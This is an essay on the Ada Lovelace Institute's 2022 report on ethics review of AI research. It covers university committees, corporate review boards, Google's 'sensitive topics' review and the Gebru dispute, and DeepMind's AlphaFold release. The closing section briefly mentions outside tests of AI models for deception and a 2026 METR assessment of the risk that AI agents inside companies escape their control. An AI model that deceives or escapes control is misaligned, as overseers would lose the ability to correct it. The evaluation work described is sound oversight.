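# Mylene Petermann's report on ethics review in corporate AI labs and at AI conferences

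## The report and the research that university ethics committees miss

At most universities and some companies, a Research Ethics Committee (REC), called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States, checks research for ethical problems before it begins. The committee reads a researcher's proposal and can approve it, ask for changes or turn it down. RECs grew out of medicine, where a doctor studies a patient in person. In artificial intelligence (AI), a researcher often downloads a large set of photographs or posts, trains a model on it, and may never learn who the people in the data are.

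The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap*, published on 13 December 2022, examines how well RECs handle research of this sort. The institute, a British body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, produced the report with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Much of the report concerns universities, but it also covers review boards inside technology companies, whose secrecy it criticises, and the ethics rules of conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning.

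Five people wrote the report: Mylene Petermann and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Niccolo Tempini of Exeter, Kirstie Whitaker of the Turing Institute, and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who runs the consultancy Kairoi. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, gave £100,000. Exeter's library record for Petermann, Tempini and colleagues (2022) lists the Turing Institute as a second sponsor. Petermann's name comes first, but the report has no credits for individual parts, so its arguments belong to all five.

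### One review, before the work starts

A university researcher who wants to study people fills in an application that describes the method and the risks they foresee. Many RECs then sort applications with a checklist. They send an application to the full committee if, for example, the project involves children or another vulnerable group, or the researcher will deceive people, such as by opening a fake account to watch an online community. Otherwise one or two members may approve it, sometimes after looking only at how the researcher will store and protect the data.

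The committee works from the researcher's own account of the risks, adds any it can think of, and may ask for changes. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute report, no further check is required after approval, although US federal rules require continuing review of some riskier studies at least once a year. Still, committees everywhere mainly judge a plan. This suits a drug trial better than a machine learning project, where researchers may not know what a model can infer about people until they have trained it.

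The members are mostly unpaid volunteers, and their decisions vary from board to board. Silberman and Kahn's 2011 survey of research on IRBs, which the report cites, found that some boards had approved projects unconditionally while others had heavily restricted or rejected similar ones.

The five authors distinguish three kinds of ethical risk. Research process harms, such as a loss of privacy or a lack of informed consent, fall on the people who take part in a study or whose data it uses. Research integrity is about whether the work is honest, sound and repeatable. Broader societal impact covers the effects on people and the environment beyond the study, including misuse of the results.

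RECs deal almost entirely with harms caused by the research process. They leave integrity largely to peer reviewers and whistleblowers, who usually come in after the work is done. No one regularly reviews broader societal impact. When a REC weighs the risks to participants, it may count the study's benefit to society, but it does not count the study's possible harm.

In the United States, review boards are limited by law as well as habit. The journalist Sophia Chen reported in 2017, in *AI Research Is in Desperate Need of an Ethical Watchdog*, that they are not allowed to judge a study by its potential social consequences. The report's first recommendation, that RECs start asking about those consequences, is hard to apply at an American university, because it cannot simply add the question to its IRB's federal duties.

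Stanford University set up a separate board, the Ethics and Society Review, in 2021 to address this gap. Researchers who want money from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI must first describe the harm their project could do to society and how they would reduce it, then satisfy a faculty panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute authors cite the board's pilot, which had 41 submissions, as good practice. In the pilot, 58% of submitters felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The results are encouraging, though they come from people whose funding depended on the panel.

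### Two ways past the committee

Some AI research never reaches a REC, partly because the rules cover research on "human subjects" and much AI work does not fit the definition. Jake Metcalf, an ethicist at the research institute Data & Society, explains the American rules in *The study has been approved by the IRB*, an essay for the research group Pervade (pervade_team, 2017). He says federal rules apply when a study uses new, non-public data and getting those data means intervening in someone's life or body, as an interview or a blood draw does. Training a model on an existing dataset usually does neither.

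Chen gives the example of NamePrism, a program that guesses a person's ethnicity and nationality from their name with about 80% accuracy. Researchers affiliated with Stony Brook University and several internet companies trained it on millions of names from Twitter and email contact lists, then released it. They did not have to go through a university review board, and they made up their own safeguards, including a limit of a thousand names an hour for anonymous users. The program's stated purpose was to detect discrimination, but an employer could also use it to discriminate.

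The other gap is research on data that are already public or that another researcher has collected. Most research ethics guidelines exempt this work, on the assumption that it adds little risk. That is sensible for anonymous census tables, as Metcalf accepts. The exemption is harder to defend for Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 faces that its makers took from a photo-sharing site and released for reuse. People who posted holiday pictures did not agree to help build face recognition. Removing names is not always enough either, since someone may be able to identify people by combining an "anonymous" dataset with another one.

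Withdrawing a dataset does not close this gap. Because of ethical concerns, Duke University took down a set of videos recorded on its campus, but computer vision researchers kept using copies. Workshop participants also said it was unclear whether RECs count the people whom researchers pay to label data as human subjects.

Sending every such project to a full committee could lead researchers to give up on some of them. The report cites evidence of researchers abandoning studies because review took too long, and its authors accept that full scrutiny of everything may be too burdensome. They want the deeper review for high-risk work, so someone must decide which projects are high-risk.

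### The study of faces and sexual orientation

The report's most famous example is a study by Stanford researchers Wang and Kosinski, published in 2018 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, they began with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating site and kept 35,326 clear pictures of 14,776 white people, half of whom had described themselves as gay. The researchers used an existing face recognition program to turn each face into a set of numbers, then trained a model to predict sexual orientation from them.

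They then tested the model on pairs of people, one gay and one straight. With one photograph of each person, it correctly identified the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each, its accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Pairs make the task easier than it is in real life. In *Author Note*, a public defence of the study, Kosinski and Wang give a more realistic example of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men whom a model of this accuracy ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight.

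Both the researchers and their critics thought that using such a tool on real people would be terrible, but they disagreed about whether that danger justified the study. Kosinski and Wang argued that companies and governments already had the technology and that gay people deserved a warning. Metcalf replied that gay people had always known that surveillance would fall hardest on them and did not need data scientists to tell them.

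The Ada Lovelace Institute report says the study's images came from the internet, so the work was not human subjects research "and therefore passed ethics review" at Stanford. The report gives the same explanation for a study that recognised Uighur faces in China. The notes to this passage cite the two scientific papers but no document from either ethics committee.

The answer is probably too simple for the Stanford study. Kosinski and Wang state that the IRB approved the research. After a public outcry, the journal reexamined the paper, which it had already accepted. Inside Higher Ed reported that the journal was looking at how the IRB had assessed the project, among other things. The American Psychological Association, which owns the journal, checked the researchers' documents to confirm that the IRB had vetted the study, and the study passed.

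None of this shows the board's reasons. Metcalf noted in the pervade_team essay that Stanford had not released the application, and suggested that the board had "likely" just decided that the work posed no new risk to the people in the photographs. The report cites this essay in its introduction but states a reason as fact, while Metcalf only guessed at one.

There are two further grounds for doubt. The human judges in the experiment were paid workers recruited online, so the board may have had ordinary human subjects to consider, however it viewed the photographs. Wang and Kosinski also state on their data page that Stanford's IRB gave permission to publish the anonymised data, which would be a little odd if the board had considered the photographs outside its remit.

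This study is a weak example of research escaping review for lack of human subjects, because a board reviewed and approved it. It is a much better example of how RECs neglect broader societal impact, since the board had no authority to weigh the harm that people later argued about.

The study has since raised questions of research integrity too. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, compared the shared data with the published results. The researchers warn in their notes that they added random noise and reordered the face data, so results may be "minimally different" from those in the paper. The blogger thought the differences were larger than that, but admitted not knowing the full story. Kosinski and Wang name two teams that they say replicated the finding with independently collected data. Altering data can protect the people in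 a dataset but makes a result harder to check. The report describes a similar conflict between openness and privacy across AI research.

### What the authors did and what they recommend

The five authors reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. They looked only at the UK, Europe and the USA. They warn that little has been written about corporate research ethics committees, that most of it comes from the companies, and that they could not easily verify it.

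The evidence about universities is firmer because it rests on published research. Even there, the report describes what "some" or "several" participants thought without giving counts, so readers can't easily tell a common complaint from a rare one. The circle of people involved was also fairly small. Two of the report's three reviewers, Edward Dove and Will Hawkins, are also listed as participants, and two of the three ethics review processes described in the appendix belong to institutions that helped produce the report. The findings are still worth considering, but they are the views of people who already worked on the problem.

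The authors name six challenges:

1. Many RECs lack the resources, expertise and training to review AI research.
2. Traditional research ethics principles, which come from medicine, fit AI research poorly.
3. Principles specific to AI research are still emerging, and RECs apply them inconsistently.
4. Projects that span several institutions, or join universities with companies, make inconsistent decisions more likely.
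5. RECs struggle to review harms that arise later in a project or beyond it.
6. Corporate RECs lack transparency.

They make eight recommendations:

1. RECs should require statements of broader societal impact.
2. RECs should review high-risk work at several stages.
3. RECs should recruit members from more disciplines and from affected groups.
4. Institutions should build training hubs and share what they learn.
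5. Corporate labs should be more open and consult outsiders.
6. Policymakers should help develop international principles for AI research.
7. Funders, conferences and journals should reward ethical reflection.
8. Governments and institutions should put more money into ethics review.

Workshop participants disagreed about how much force the impact statements should have. Some did not want a REC to reject a proposal over its effects on society, because that would let institutions decide which research is acceptable and have committees policing things that had not happened. They preferred that researchers write the statement without anyone grading it. Others expected the statements to reveal a few cases where the danger was clearly too great, and wanted RECs to act on those. The report leaves the question open, but the answer matters. Wang and Kosinski discussed the dangers of their work at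 length in their own paper, so a rule that asked only for a statement would not have changed their study.

The report had some influence before it was published. *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a page by UKRI, the public body that includes the AHRC, described the report as still expected in June 2022. It announced that the AHRC had already built the recommendations into its new Responsible AI Programme, and that the UK Research Integrity Office and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation were exploring how funders could encourage researchers to think about societal impact. This is real uptake, though the account comes from the funder's side.

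After the report's publication, Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* presented its findings to university readers. The Ada Lovelace Institute held a public event where Petermann spoke alongside Dawn Bloxwich of the AI company DeepMind, and Kherroubi Garcia (2023) wrote a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The article, event and summary publicized the findings but did not test them.

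The diagnosis was not new. By 2017, Chen reported, Metcalf and researchers from six other institutions had formed Pervade and won $3 million from the US National Science Foundation. They had four years to develop a clearer ethical process for big data research, for both universities and companies to use.

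## How companies review their own AI research

By 2022 several technology companies had set up their own ethics committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute report calls them corporate RECs and names Microsoft Research, Meta Research and Google Brain as notable examples. Companies have a lot of freedom in designing these committees. In the United States, the federal rule that requires an IRB covers government-funded human subjects research but not privately funded research.

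The five authors rely mostly on what company staff told them, usually without naming the company. Their account therefore combines practices from different companies, and there is no evidence that any one company follows all of them.

### What companies review

Several companies said they have a REC for research on human subjects, much as universities do. A participant from one company pointed out that "a lot of AI research does not involve human subjects" or their data. For example, a model may learn from environmental measurements. Most universities would not review such a project, but this company has a separate process in which reviewers consider the project's possible broader impact and whether it fits the company's public commitments or ethical principles.

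The question about impact covers risks that a check on data handling can miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a system that Facebook researchers built to detect suicidal intent in users' posts. The company could share the results with police, who would check on the person. The posts were not medical records, so the rules that bind a mental health professional did not apply to what the system inferred from them.

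The question about public commitments is less demanding than it sounds, because a company writes its own commitments and can change them.

Facebook, now Meta, is the main company to have published an account of its process. In 2014 it caused public concern with a study of users' emotions, in which researchers altered people's news feeds without their consent and showed some of them more negative content. Two years later, Jackman and Kanerva described the company's research review in a law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's summary of the article, Facebook considered what a study would add to public knowledge and whether it might have wider benefits and implications for society. The Institute warns that the process may have changed significantly since 2016. The article is also the company's own account, and the Institute's report lists Kanerva among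 its workshop participants and interviewees.

One organisation gives its researchers a list of "banned" datasets. These are public collections that researchers elsewhere commonly use, but whose makers may not have respected people's privacy or obtained their consent. Researchers can check the list before starting work, and reviewers do not have to investigate the same dataset for each new project. The report suggests that universities keep such lists too. Some workshop participants thought that a few research institutions already did.

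### Red lines

Companies also rule out some kinds of research. The best-known example is from 2018. After employees protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google said it would not pursue weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". DeepMind, which has the same parent company, signed a separate pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, as did more than 50 other companies.

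The 2024 paper *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* found that Google and DeepMind were unusual, because most other statements of AI principles left out weapons and surveillance or stopped short of a ban. The paper also suggests that employees had some power over which of the company's projects went ahead because skilled AI researchers were scarce.

Some workshop participants said that written principles made it clearer which ethical concerns a company's researchers should think about, while others said that neither staff nor outsiders could see how companies applied them. Many of the academics said they did not use red lines, because a ban on a whole area of research might conflict with academic openness. Only a handful of academic institutions have signed the pledge on autonomous weapons, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute report.

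The academics have a point about bans on whole subjects, but Google's rule was narrower. It depended on a technology's principal purpose, which left a lot of research open. A program that follows cars on traffic cameras might also help guide a drone strike, but injuring people is not its principal purpose. Someone would still have to review the project and decide whether the danger was acceptable.

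In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. This shows how weakly a voluntary commitment binds the company that made it. At companies where reviewers check projects against public commitments, dropping a commitment also gives them fewer grounds to object.

### When reviewers step in, and what they can do

A university REC normally judges a plan once, but one corporate REC described a continuous process to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its reviewers may meet a research team during data collection and again before publication. After publication, they check whether the effects they had worried about happened.

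The report expresses uncertainty about whether other companies did this, but it later cites several participants who described reviews at various stages, including near publication. Both statements can be true if several companies review a project more than once but only one reviews it again after publication.

A member of one corporate REC argued that reviews should start early, because a review at publication can come too late. By then the team has chosen its data, trained its model and written its paper, so a reviewer who finds a serious problem has few options.

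The reviewers are employees from different parts of the company. At one company, the committee includes people from engineering, research, legal and operations, and advises on entire research programmes as well as single projects.

Company review boards differ in how much power they have. Some workshop participants said that certain boards can only make recommendations, which a team may ignore. Other boards can approve a project, halt it, or send it back to an earlier stage with specific changes to make. Microsoft Research's *Advancing transparency*, a blog post about responsible AI research, calls Aether the company's "internal advisory body" on AI ethics. That description leaves Aether's influence unclear, since managers may follow an advisory body's recommendations almost every time. The Ada Lovelace Institute report has no figures on how often any company's board has stopped a project.

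The Ada Lovelace Institute report draws on *Ethics Owners*, a 2020 outside study of company ethics work by Emanuel Moss and Jake Metcalf for Data & Society. The title refers to the people responsible for ethics inside technology companies. The report cites the study as evidence that boards differ in power and that some companies review work repeatedly. It also cites their finding that ethics work in Silicon Valley was often mainly about corporate values, legal risk and compliance, and did not systematically address moral, social and racial justice. Company reviewers might also neglect harm that was already happening, or fail to examine the company's own incentives.

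This criticism suggests that a stronger board is not always better. A board that can halt projects might use that power to protect the company from embarrassment, as critics feared Google would with its "sensitive topics" review. The report notes a similar problem at universities, citing Hedgecoe (2015), who found that concern for an institution's reputation can drive the decisions of its research ethics committee.

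### The Microsoft and Google examples

The introduction to the Ada Lovelace Institute report mentions two cases of "unethical research being approved" at companies: a Microsoft chatbot that could spread disinformation, and a Google paper that the report says contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population.

The Microsoft system, DeepCom, generates comments on news articles. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Read, Attend and Comment*. One neural network extracts the important points from an article, and a second generates a comment about them. The team trained the system on real news articles and readers' comments in Chinese and English. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and two at Beihang University in Beijing.

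The Register's *This won't end well* (2019) reported that the first version of the paper, posted in September, described benefits such as starting a discussion on a news site with few comments, but did not mention any malicious uses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said the technique's main uses seemed to be "trolling and disinformation".

In a revised version of the paper, dated 1 October, the researchers warned that people could use such comments at scale "for purposes of political manipulation or persuasion". They added that they intended a chatbot to write the comments and readers to be told so. Microsoft told the Register that the September version had been a draft. In Vice's *Microsoft used machine learning to make a bot that comments on news*, a spokesperson said that the team addressed the risks in the paper. However, The Irish Times' *Microsoft creates bot that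 generates fake news comments* noted that the code was available on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Anyone with the technical skill could use it without telling readers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute is right that the system could spread disinformation, although The Register thought the system's short comments were probably too simple to cause much harm. The Institute's claim that Microsoft approved unethical research is harder to support. The Register's article does not mention an ethics review at Microsoft. A board may have passed the paper without asking about misuse, or no board may have seen it. In the first case Microsoft would need better criteria, and in the second it would need to review more of its research.

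The Google example is even harder to assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute report does not name the paper, explain how it contributed to surveillance or identify who approved it. It cites as evidence a 2019 Financial Times article on Western AI researchers who had partnered with Chinese surveillance firms. Such partnerships raise serious ethical questions, but readers cannot judge whether a review should have stopped the Google researchers' work unless they know what it involved.

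### Repeated review as a recommendation

Recommendation 2 of the Ada Lovelace Institute report would bring repeated review to universities as well as companies, especially for high-risk research. The authors divide a project into four stages, adapting a scheme by Burr and Leslie (2021):

1. **Design.** The institution checks that new funders and partners share its ethical standards, and decides which projects need a review. Researchers can help by assessing their own project's risks with a standard form, as the UK Statistics Authority has them do.
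2. **Development.** The REC carries out its usual review. It also gives the team someone to contact if the project's aims or methods change in a way that creates new risks. A specialist sub-committee might handle health or social media data.
3. **Before publication.** The researchers reconsider the risks in light of what they have found. The REC can advise them on whether to release data or code that people could use to cause harm.
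4. **After deployment.** Two or three years later, the REC looks back at a group of projects that had needed substantial ethical review. It examines who has cited the work, how the press received it, and whether the expected harms and benefits occurred.

Not every review has to be formal or happen on a fixed date. Workshop participants suggested that each team and its REC agree on milestones that would trigger an interim review, such as applying for a grant or adding a research partner. Between formal reviews, the team could discuss its work informally with colleagues or outside experts.

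The review before publication would have been the most useful for DeepCom. A reviewer who read the September draft could have asked why it did not mention propaganda and whether the team should release the code. The review after deployment comes too late to prevent harm from the project, but a committee could learn from it which of its worries tend to come true.

According to the report, its proposals could require "multiples of the current time commitments" of REC members and officers, who would need more pay. The Alan Turing Institute, which was moving to its own continuous process when the report came out, expected to need a pool of practising researchers to act as reviewers, permanent specialist staff, and people with the authority to reject a project that already had funding. The report also cites Ferretti and colleagues (2021), who warn that oversight could become inefficient if committees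 overlap or repeat each other's work.

The authors want RECs to guide researchers more and police them less, and they expect informal reviews to make committee members more like advisers. Researchers may speak more openly to an adviser than to someone who can end their project. But a committee that only advises cannot stop a team that ignores it, which is presumably why the Turing Institute wanted people who could say no.

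The case for Recommendation 2 rests mostly on reasoning, and there is little evidence yet of how well repeated review works. The examples are a few companies' descriptions of their own practice and a Turing Institute process that was still in development. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that further research is needed.

### Uneven, but often broader than university review

A project like DeepCom could be treated very differently depending on where its creators worked, because companies differ in what they review, when they review it and how much power their reviewers have. A company that reviews only human subjects research might let it through without questions, since the data were comments people had already posted online. A company with a separate process for other research would ask about the project's effects on society. If that company's board could only advise, the team could publish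 over its objections, but a board with more power could hold back the paper or the code.

Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that corporate RECs tend to look at a wider range of issues than university ones. People who had developed review processes in industry said the traditional model could be too slow and cumbersome for product development, and some companies had designed a different process. Companies also tend to have more money for the work, so they can employ full-time staff to train researchers, study the ethics of AI and map a project's possible effects.

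## Company secrecy and the report's remedy

Corporate RECs have a wider remit and larger budgets, but outsiders see very little of their work because companies generally keep their review criteria and decisions private. This lack of transparency is the sixth challenge in the report. Even some corporate researchers said they could not tell what kind of work was acceptable.

None of the corporate RECs that the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to had an outside expert or a member of the public on its board, so employees alone decided what counted as a risk. US federal rules, by contrast, require IRBs to have at least five members, including one who is independent of the institution.

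A company can still ask outsiders about a particular project, but many companies first want them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, to protect trade secrets and sensitive data and to avoid tipping off rivals. The agreement carries heavy penalties for revealing confidential information and may never expire. According to the report, signing can be daunting for people from civil society or marginalised groups, whose views a company may most need. Anyone who signs may also be unable to tell the public that the company ignored their advice.

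As a result, when a company changes or stops a study, outsiders cannot tell whom it was protecting. For example, a company that holds back a paper showing that its software leaks private messages may be protecting the people who wrote the messages, or it may be avoiding embarrassment. This also matters to universities that work with companies, since a partner worried about its reputation could censor their findings.

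### Google's "sensitive topics" review

The report's main example is a review that Google introduced in 2020. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story based on internal documents and interviews, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These included face analysis and the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. The list had dozens of other subjects, such as China, the oil industry, COVID-19 and bias in Google's services.

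Google told staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". A review for all of these covers both the public's interests and the company's. The example is also partly about control over publication, because lawyers and public relations staff are not an ethics committee. The report does not clearly separate this control from ethics review.

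Reuters found that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to show its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services like YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide "from the real challenges". The researchers removed all references to Google products. They had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation in their draft, while in the published paper they wrote that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

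The second paper was about understanding foreign languages. According to one source, its authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to.

The third paper showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the authors removed a discussion of copyright and European privacy law. In February 2021, co-author Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues to complain about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers, according to another Reuters story, published by BusinessLIVE as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references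 to Google technology.

Google replied that it had no problem with the paper's subject and had edited it thoroughly because the authors used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain the removal of a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not the removal of "concerns".

The Ada Lovelace Institute authors conflate these cases when they write that in at least three instances Google told researchers to "strike a more positive tone" and to remove references to its products. Reuters reported the instruction about tone for only one paper, and the published translation paper still names Google Translate.

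### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

The report's other Google example concerns Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper about large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. They surveyed known problems, including the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of finding biases in so much text, and reported no new experiments.

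Gebru gave her side in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In November, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager ordered her to retract it by the following week. When she asked who had objected and what she could change, she learned only that her manager could read her a confidential document.

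The journalist Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes the document from Gebru's recollection and notes. It included complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, but no specific edits. Google had also given her the option of taking her name and those of several colleagues off the paper instead of retracting it.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave the company's account in an email that Platformer also published. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers then decided it was not good enough to publish. They thought it ignored newer research on making language models more efficient and less biased. Dean later criticised the paper for using environmental data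 that were "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the paper's citation.

Gebru then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after preparing her team. She also sent colleagues the email in which she accused Google of silencing marginalised people. Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, though she had not agreed to leave that day. It said parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

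Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised to look into how she came to leave. Dean eventually said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity".

Quality may not have been Google's only concern. The conference accepted the paper, and researchers told Simonite that missing citations normally lead to a revision. One Google employee said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, the company's main businesses. Others suspected a turf war with rival ethics teams. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Google said managers had explained so little to Gebru partly because they feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

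The case supports the complaint about secrecy, but the Ada Lovelace Institute authors get some of it wrong. They write that Google blocked the paper under the "sensitive topics" policy, but Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through that review, and Dean called the process a regular one. They also say the case became public in 2021, although it had been in the news since December 2020.

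At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". Google was testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects, and executives said most papers would not need extra vetting. The public learned of these plans because someone gave Reuters a recording.

### What Recommendation 5 asks for

The report's remedy, Recommendation 5, is for companies to publish their ethics review criteria and process, including how reviewers reach decisions. Companies should also release transparency reports that state how many studies they approved, amended and rejected, and why. They should include some example cases, which can be hypothetical.

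The report also recommends that companies consult outside experts more regularly and "ideally" give some of them seats on review boards. These members should include people with first-hand experience of the problems a technology might cause.

Part of this was already under discussion. Simonite reports that in April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how, and for companies to set up ways for researchers to blow the whistle.

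The Ada Lovelace Institute report does not include a template for a transparency report. The table below shows what one might contain, using entirely invented figures for an imaginary company that reviewed 280 studies in a year.

| Decision | Studies | Grounds |
|---|---:|---|
| Approved unchanged | 212 | Met the published criteria |
| Approved after changes | 61 | Privacy or consent (33); possible misuse (17); legal or commercial risk (11) |
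| Rejected | 7 | Possible misuse (4); privacy or consent (2); legal or commercial risk (1) |

An accompanying case might describe a program like Microsoft's comment generator, DeepCom, and explain why the reviewers let the team publish the paper but not the code.

A reader could see that the company intervened in 68 studies, 12 of them to protect itself legally or commercially. If that number doubled the next year, journalists and staff could ask why. The low number of rejections would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that researchers were careful, that reviewers were lenient, or that teams dropped their most doubtful ideas before review.

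The company would also choose how to label its decisions. A reviewer worried about bad press could record the problem as "possible misuse", and Google might have listed Gebru's paper under poor scientific quality. Outside board members would help because they could read the paper and dispute the label. Published rules would also have let people check whether Google had treated her paper like any other.

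### Trade secrets and universities

Some workshop participants objected that competitors could learn about a company's research plans from its disclosures. The report suggests that companies discuss ethical questions with outsiders in general terms, without confidential details. The Partnership on AI, an organisation where AI companies discuss common problems, already offers a partly private place for this. The report also says that companies should disclose what they did as a result, so that the discussions lead to change.

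This is a reasonable compromise, but people who know little about a project can only give general advice. The objection is also weak against much of Recommendation 5, because a company can publish its criteria and a table of decisions without identifying any project. Seating outsiders on a board is harder, because they need to see unreleased work. A confidentiality agreement makes sense for them, as long as it lets them say in general terms whether the board is doing its job.

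Universities are not fully open either. Hedgecoe described their concern for reputation, and other studies have found that RECs often do not explain how they assessed a project's risks. Yet the report asks less of universities than of companies. It suggests that universities keep past applications as examples for researchers and committee members, with permission where necessary, but does not ask them to publish yearly totals of approvals and rejections. There is a good case for asking both universities and companies to publish these totals.

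### DeepMind and the claim that no lab had published its criteria

The authors say they found no corporate AI lab that had released its policies and criteria for ethics review, and none with outside experts on its board. Facebook's 2016 article is a partial exception to the first claim, since it described what the company's reviewers considered. DeepMind had also published an account of its process three months before the report, and the authors cite it as good practice.

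*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) explains how DeepMind decided to release AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The company's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to review projects, papers and collaborations. Its members came from fields including machine learning, ethics, security and policy. For AlphaFold, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts on subjects such as biosecurity and human rights.

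DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions that were probably unreliable, but biologists it consulted persuaded it to include them with clear warnings. Discussions with experts also made DeepMind more confident that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. Many experts argued for free access, and the committee endorsed a release that included open code and a public database.

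DeepMind did consult experts, but it chose them, and its own committee made the decision. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues list general principles, including a refusal to work on weapons. They do not say how the committee weighs benefits against risks or how many projects it has stopped, and they name no outside members. The report's claim therefore holds for DeepMind as of 2022.

The Ada Lovelace Institute report also mentions an unnamed company that consulted over 25 experts on a biomedical project. The project may be AlphaFold again, since the report lists Dawn Bloxwich, who co-wrote DeepMind's account, among its participants and interviewees. If so, the report's two apparent examples of thorough consultation are the same case.

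DeepMind said it had worked with 50 experts on the next version, AlphaFold 3, but outsiders did not know why it initially published the system without open code in 2024. In an opinion article for ASBMB, a society of biochemists, a critic noted that the editor of *Nature* had appeared to give biosecurity as a reason, but that DeepMind had never explicitly done so.

By 2025 Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind) had reportedly become more cautious about publishing in general. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised a Financial Times investigation in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members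 that a paper was worth publishing.

Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so a wish to make Google look good cannot explain every case. These are staff accounts of unpublished rules, much like the evidence about Google in 2020.

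### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outsiders have gained much more access to AI companies since 2022, but mostly to examine models and safety practices. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside tests included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape the companies' control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers of a redacted report need this kind of assurance, and a corporate REC could give it too.

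METR (2026) also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers the danger of models automating research. METR published an original and an updated review, explained the differences between them, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. Outsiders could therefore follow some of the argument between Anthropic and METR.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

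OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

These agreements weaken the trade-secrets objection, because two companies with many secrets to protect have let outsiders study confidential work and publish their findings. But the agreements meet only part of Recommendation 5. Testing whether a model can hack a network does not check whether researchers obtained consent for their data or whether lawyers softened a paper, and access to a model does not give evaluators a vote on which studies go ahead.

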